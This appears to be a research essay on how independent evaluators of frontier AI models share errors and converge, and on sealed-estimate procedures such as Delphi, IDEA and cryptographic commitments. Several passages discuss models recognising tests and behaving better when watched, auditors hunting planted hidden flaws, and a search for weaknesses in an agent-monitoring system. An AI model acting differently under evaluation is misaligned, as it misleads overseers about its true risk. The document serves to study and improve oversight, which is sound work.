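| November 2026 | Assessment of research speed | Private report, unreleased data, interviews | Redact any non-public information |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) came out after Anthropic's announcement but under the older terms. The reviewers describe it as fairly lightweight and write that Anthropic's comments led to small changes but didn't alter their conclusions.

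Outside evaluators also work together directly. METR's *Updates* page lists a project from October 2026 in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new ones. Two people who work together can follow up each other's discoveries immediately, but they produce one set of findings, so an official has no second estimate to compare it with.

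### Depending on the company for access

According to its website, METR is funded by donations, and companies give it free access to their models. This removes the most obvious reason for METR to be lenient. By contrast, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better.

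An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs the company to give it access. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the study and smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

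METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices may be reasonable on its own. But every evaluator that needs the same company's cooperation has the same reason to make them, so they can add to the shared error b. Open reports might increase the pressure to make them, if the company could see from the interim judgements which evaluator was about to be the most critical.

The pilot also let companies leave unannounced at any time before they approved the use of their private information. METR had prepared a private report for each company, so in principle a company could have left because it disliked its report. In the extreme case where every company left if its private report was more severe than the truth, and errors were normally distributed, the remaining reports would understate the risk by 0.8σ on average, or about sixfold when σ is a factor of ten. The report on the pilot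 names four participants, and there is no sign that any others left, but under these terms a departure would not have been made public.

The later arrangement at Anthropic gives METR more freedom, but during the autumn study the company could still decline individual requests for information. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

### Errors that every evaluator shares

Evaluators who get their facts from the developer will share the developer's mistakes. For its September 2026 summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. A second evaluator with the same 212 scores would have had little chance of noticing an error in them. In the 2025 review, METR likewise couldn't check Anthropic's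 estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

METR often has some evidence of its own. For its March 2026 review, METR (2026) used its measurements of the length of tasks Opus 4.6 can complete and early results from unreleased tests. Such evidence makes a second opinion worth having because Anthropic's errors can't affect it in the same way.

Evaluators' tests can all fail at once. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a limit to what the model could do. The model solved some that METR had never seen a public model solve. METR couldn't establish an upper limit, so it relied partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. When a model gets close to the top of a test, the result shows only that its ability is at least that high. Five evaluators who use the same test will all learn only this, and their results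 will agree closely because they share the test.

Harder tasks would help measure a model's abilities, but there is less agreement about how to measure its intentions. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

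Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better as a result. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in the March 2026 review. METR thought such awareness might have weakened the company's alignment tests, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of the company's case that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude's errors may well be related to those of the models under assessment.

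A simple calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well in those. The tests then show a rate 1 − r times the true one, which on the log scale is a shared error of

b = log₁₀(1 − r).

If r is 50 percent, every evaluator reports half the true rate. At 90 percent they report a tenth of it, and at 99 percent a hundredth. Averaging more reports or letting evaluators see one another's figures doesn't correct the error, because all the figures are too low by the same factor.

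Disclosure can help if some tests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000, but the model recognises 90 percent of the tests that evaluators A and B use and only half of C's. With enough tests, A and B find a rate of 1 in 10,000 and C finds 1 in 2,000. The average on the log scale is about 1 in 5,800, which is further from the true rate than C's own figure. If A and B see only C's number, they may take it for an ordinary error and persuade C to move its estimate toward theirs. If they can run C's tests, they will find the higher rate too. METR's 2025 review warns that it may be hard to compare how recognisable tests are by reading what a model writes, since a model might learn to recognise tests without ever mentioning it in its reasoning.

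### What a direct comparison would need

These reviews don't show whether METR would have been more accurate if it had written its judgement before reading Anthropic's report. METR's account of the 2025 pilot mentions no second team assessing the same models without the report, and its list of publications up to November 2026 includes no experiment on sealed and visible reporting. Readers have to infer the effect from experiments on students, grant reviewers and radiologists, who had different information and different reasons to agree.

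If one METR team assessed the risk of Opus 4 without seeing the company's view and a second team assessed it after seeing that view, comparing their results would show only how far the company had shifted the second team's judgment. Nobody could tell which team was closer to the true risk, because that risk is unknown.

Experimenters could get around this by using models whose flaws they know. Researchers have already trained a model to have a hidden flaw and then asked auditors to find it. Experimenters could give one such model to many teams, let half of them see other teams' interim conclusions, and count how many in each half found the flaw. A further group could see the other teams' evidence but not their conclusions, which would separate the benefit of shared evidence from the influence of seeing others' conclusions.

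The flaw would have to be difficult to find, because if nearly every team finds it alone, seeing other teams' work can make little difference. METR wasn't surprised that auditors had succeeded in the existing studies, since the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger.

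## Procedures that seal the first report and reveal it later

An official can ask evaluators to each submit an independent, sealed estimate, then see what the others found and revise their own estimate. Forecasters and risk analysts have used such procedures since the 1950s, and several groups have recently used them to estimate risks from AI.

### Delphi, IDEA and estimate-talk-estimate

The RAND Corporation developed the oldest of these procedures, Delphi. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the steps. Experts read the same briefing and privately write down an estimate and their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree, where they disagree and why the outliers differ. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle.

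Experts in a Delphi group see one another's figures and arguments without names, so powerful or dogmatic members have less influence. *BARD* (2020) cites a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, which found that Delphi groups generally made better short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities than groups that talked freely. They also generally did better than the average of their members' first answers. The comparison with the average matters more to an official, who could get that average from sealed reports alone. But stopping when the estimates settle is risky, because estimates also settle when evaluators copy one another.

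In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert investigates the question and privately gives a best guess with an upper and a lower bound. The experts then see how their figures compare, discuss the evidence and any different readings of the question, and privately estimate again. They don't have to agree, because a facilitator combines the second estimates by formula. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, a study that used IDEA, kept scores anonymous in both rounds to protect people from peer pressure.

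Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 76 people in eight groups. They answered 14 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would strand. When the data came in, the combined estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and the second round had improved both.

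In estimate-talk-estimate, people make an estimate, have an ordinary conversation, and then estimate again, so everyone knows who said what. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) reports that the average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of 5,180 individual answers. Seven simple rules for combining numbers couldn't reproduce the groups' accuracy, which suggests that people had exchanged reasons as well as figures. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), AI models' private estimates also became more accurate after they deliberated in groups of three.

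Conversation doesn't always work better than exchanging only numerical estimates. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, explain that conversation tends to concentrate influence in a few people, which can help or hurt a group, as the hubs did in Becker's earlier experiment. Exchanging only estimates has a steadier effect.

### How far estimates of AI risk moved

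SaferAI, a nonprofit that builds quantitative models of AI risk, published first and second estimates from a small pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with a language model's help, knowing that the group's chance without a model was 25 percent. They made a separate estimate for each of five hacking tasks, given that it was the hardest one the model could solve. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

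The published table contains 29 pairs of first and second estimates. Ten estimates didn't change, and the median change was one percentage point. The largest change, from 75 to 30 percent on the easiest task, apparently came from the discussion clearing up a misreading.

The experts talked in two separate groups, and looking at each group separately shows a larger pattern behind these small changes. On the fourth task, estimates in Group A ranged from 40 to 60 percent before discussion and from 55 to 60 percent after it. In Group B, estimates of 32 and 35 percent both became 33. Estimates converged within each group, but the gap between the group averages grew from 18 to 25 points. Group A had come to think that a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help unskilled criminals, while Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to resemble real malware work. They can't both be right,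 and an official who heard from only one group would have seen near-agreement.

The pilot also shows how a seal can fail. The experts discussed each task before they saw the next, so only their first estimates on the first task came before any discussion. On the fifth task, one expert in Group B wrote that the discussion had changed what he or she should focus on. Evaluators who judge several risks should seal their first estimates for all of them before discussing any of the risks.

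*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's larger study, sealed experts' first estimates and revealed them later. Nine experts made estimates for one ransomware scenario on their own, met in an online workshop, and then estimated again. SaferAI tells experts that they need not agree or even change their minds (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). The researchers also tried simulated experts, all played by one language model, and found that a second round didn't significantly change the quality of their estimates, perhaps because copies of one model have little private evidence to exchange.

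*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, run with 272 experts between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and unsigned comments. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. This discourages copying but may also discourage learning. By the end of the study, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 percent on average if nobody took extra precautions. The data are public, so others should be able to measure how far the ratings moved.

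Long discussion can also leave people's estimates largely unchanged. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One side put the chance at 20 percent and the other at 0.12 percent, and neither moved substantially toward the other.

### Committing to an estimate, then sharing evidence

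The simplest way to seal a first estimate is to give it to a registrar who dates it and locks it away. If the evaluators don't trust anyone to do this, they can use cryptography. An evaluator adds a long random number to its report and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The evaluator publishes the fingerprint at once, and the report and number later. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the report hasn't changed. Without the random number, a rival could compute fingerprints for "1 in 100", "1 in 200" and so on until one matched.

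A fingerprint can't force an evaluator to open its report. An evaluator could also publish several fingerprints and open only the report that later looked best. The rules should allow each evaluator only one fingerprint and require a list of any reports that stay sealed.

Evaluators can next exchange test logs and findings, then write a second estimate before they see anyone else's. Any change from the first estimate comes from the evidence. If they then reveal their estimates and revise again, the last change shows how much the others' estimates influenced them. Delphi and IDEA usually reveal estimates and reasons together, so an official can't separate the two influences.

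The form of the estimate also affects how much of an evaluator's evidence it preserves. SaferAI asked its experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Saeri and colleagues had experts divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Either format preserves far more than "safe" or "low risk" does.

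### Who speaks first

In capital cases, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, spoke from most junior to most senior so that junior judges wouldn't defer to senior ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, found that this order is often not the best when experts care only about looking well informed.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and evaluators A, B and C have tests that are right 60, 65 and 70 percent of the time. If C reports first, the others repeat C's verdict, as happened in the earlier queue that began with its best evaluator, so the official learns only what C found.

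If A and B, the two weaker evaluators, report first and both say "safe", the chance that the model is safe rises to 74 percent. If tests by C, the strongest evaluator, then point to danger, the chance falls only to 54 percent, so C also says "safe". An official who holds back any model with more than a 30 percent chance of being dangerous would release this one, but would have stopped it if C had reported its own test result.

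Ottaviani and Sørensen show that with five or more experts of nearly equal reputation, no speaking order reveals all the relevant information. Replacing some experts with better ones can make herding worse, because a stronger opening statement is harder to contradict.

In the example, sealed first reports would reveal all three results, because each evaluator would start from even odds. Speaking order would still matter in the later discussion, but the first speaker could not change what the others had already written. The chair could then start with the evaluator whose evidence differs most from the rest, regardless of seniority.

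### Fixing the rule and publishing everything

Before anyone opens a report, the official should announce how to combine the estimates, which round counts and what happens if an evaluator drops out. Otherwise, the official or the company can wait for the results and argue for whichever round looks better, which brings back the winner's curse. Dropping out is common; 58 of Saeri and colleagues' 272 experts didn't complete all three rounds. If the more worried evaluators drop out more often, the remaining estimates will be too low. The official could decide in advance to use a missing evaluator's first estimate as their final one.

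Publishing every report, including those from the first round, stops a company from showing only the most lenient. But it conflicts with the anonymity that Delphi and IDEA use to protect people from pressure. Evaluators could be identified by number during the discussion and by name after the decision. Sealing the first reports helps keep evaluators from being swayed by each other, but those who know their names will be published may still make more cautious first estimates to protect their reputations.

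### A flaw in a shared test

Suppose five evaluators, A to E, test a model whose true risk is 1 in 100, and the official's limit is 1 in 300. All five use the same test, which counts a run as a failure if it reaches a time limit. The model would have completed many of the dangerous tasks in those runs with a little more time, so the estimates of A, B, C and D are ten times too low on average. E reads the logs, notices the problem and corrects its own estimate. All five seal their reports.

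| Evaluator | Sealed estimate | After all correct the flaw | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 890 |
| B | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 750 |
| C | 1 in 790 | 1 in 79 | 1 in 670 |
| D | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 560 |
| E | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| Average on the log scale | 1 in 630 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 630 |
| Evaluators who find the risk within the limit | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

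*An invented example. In the last column, each evaluator moves three quarters of the way to the group's average on the log scale.*

If the evaluators only submit sealed reports, the official sees four that put the risk below the limit and a fifth, E, that looks alarmist. The official would release the model whether going by majority vote or by the average estimate. E's report may describe the flaw, but the official would have to notice the passage, understand it and work out how the flaw affects the other four evaluators' results.

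If E shares its logs in the second stage, the other four evaluators can rerun the test with more time. Their risk estimates then rise tenfold, and no evaluator finds the model within the limit.

If the evaluators see only one another's figures, they may copy them in the second round. E assumes that four colleagues are more likely to be right than it is, so it drops its objection and moves to 1 in 400. All five now find the model within the limit, and their estimates differ by little more than a factor of two, but the average is as wrong as before.

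The archive of first estimates preserves that objection. It shows that E started at 1 in 100 and lowered its estimate fourfold without running a new test, so the official has reason to ask why. The archive can't correct the other four estimates, because someone still has to rerun the test. An archive would help more in the earlier example, where four evaluators gave half weight to the first report, because the sealed estimates had the more accurate average.

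Comparing the rounds also helps distinguish correction from copying. A's and D's sealed estimates differ by a factor of 6.3. Correcting the shared flaw changes both by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at 6.3, whereas copying cuts it to 1.6. A smaller ratio doesn't prove copying, because evaluators who correct their own private mistakes also move closer together. The official should therefore ask for a reason with every change, and treat "the others thought so" differently from "I reran the test".

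### Delay, duplication and leaks

A Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and a company may want to release a model much sooner. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts to recruit nine, and asked each of the nine for about 50 estimates, with reasons, for a single scenario. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that few people understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that assessing biological risk depends especially on expert panels, because the field lacks the decades of incident records available in cybersecurity.

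A handful of evaluators who have already run their tests could finish two rounds in days. Most of the added time would go into rerunning tests, which they would need to do anyway if someone had found a flaw.

Sealing also leads evaluators to repeat one another's work. In the earlier example of a weakness in one of ten areas, suppose five evaluators can each test one area. If they choose at random, the chance that at least one tests the right area is 41 percent. If they divide the areas among themselves, it is 50 percent. They can share their test plans in advance without revealing results. Some overlap is still useful, because a second team may notice a mistake that the first missed.

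Each person who sees the logs could leak them, and the logs may contain prompts that draw out dangerous abilities. Evaluators could publish their estimates promptly but release only a fingerprint of the full logs, and let a small group of other evaluators read the logs themselves under supervision. A leak of the estimates would instead compromise the independence of any evaluator who hasn't yet committed to one.

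### When a finding can't wait

Sealing reports is most harmful when an evaluator finds a danger in a model that people are already using. If the flaw carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm each day, waiting 30 days for a round to close raises the chance to about 3 percent. No improvement in the accuracy of the evaluators' average estimate is likely to justify that risk.

An exception could let an evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw immediately send the evidence to the company and to a named official with the power to act. The evaluator would leave out its overall estimate of the model's risk, because fixing the flaw doesn't require it. The registrar would ask every other evaluator to lock in its current estimate, however rough, before reading the warning. The company and the official would not wait for those replies, and the archive would still record what each evaluator thought beforehand.

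Any evaluator should be able to send a warning alone, but false alarms would be common. If each of five evaluators independently has a 5 percent chance of raising one, the chance of at least one is 23 percent. A warning should therefore trigger only a quick check and perhaps a short pause, and the final decision should still follow the rule announced at the start. This exception to sealing should be limited to narrowly defined cases, such as a danger that could cause serious harm before the round closes. Otherwise, an evaluator who wanted to sway the others could call any finding urgent.

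### Rewarding honest estimates

Sealing protects an honest estimate from other people's influence but doesn't give an evaluator a reason to be honest. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability she believes.

Scores for forecasts of rare catastrophes take too long to average out. Suppose a model's true annual risk is 1 in 100, and one evaluator reports that figure while another reports 1 in 1,000. The second evaluator scores better in every year without a catastrophe. After ten years, there is about a 90 percent chance that no catastrophe has happened and the second evaluator is still ahead. An official who rewarded good scores would therefore usually reward the evaluator who understated the risk.

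One alternative is to score evaluators on related questions whose answers will be known soon. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey in which 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the results of a trial that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory tasks. The participants updated their views on biological risk after learning the results. Lorenz and Fritz similarly tested how well panels of AI models could estimate known scores on hacking benchmarks. Two leading models' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. But someone who predicts test results well may still misjudge how often a dangerous ability leads to a catastrophe.

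Peer-prediction scoring needs no outcome, because it scores each report against a colleague's. But a simple bonus for agreement can reward dishonest reports. Suppose every evaluator starts out 80 percent sure that a model is safe, and each one's tests are right 70 percent of the time. An evaluator whose tests point to danger still sees a 55 percent chance that a colleague's tests point to safety, so it is more likely to earn the bonus by reporting "safe".

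Peer prediction instead turns each report into a forecast of what the colleague will say. If an evaluator says "danger", the official records a 55 percent chance that the colleague will say "safe". If it says "safe", the official records 66 percent. These are the probabilities an honest evaluator would assign after each test result. The official then applies the Brier score to the forecast. If the colleague is honest, the evaluator gets the best average score by being honest too.

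This depends on the official knowing the starting odds and how accurate the tests are, and on evaluators expecting honesty from one another. If they all say "safe" regardless of their tests, each gets a penalty of 0.11, compared with an average of 0.23 when all are honest, and nobody gains by being the first to report something else. Sealing makes it harder to copy a particular report, but it can't stop evaluators from settling on "safe" in advance.

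Peer prediction also assumes that evaluators' errors are independent, which is not true when they rely on the shared test. If E, the only evaluator that is right, is sure that its colleagues trust the flawed test and will say "safe", it expects a penalty of 0.20 for reporting the danger and 0.11 for hiding it.

An official could avoid this by paying for findings as well as estimates. Another evaluator can rerun E's test with a longer time limit and confirm the flaw within days, so the official could reward E without anyone having to know the model's true risk.
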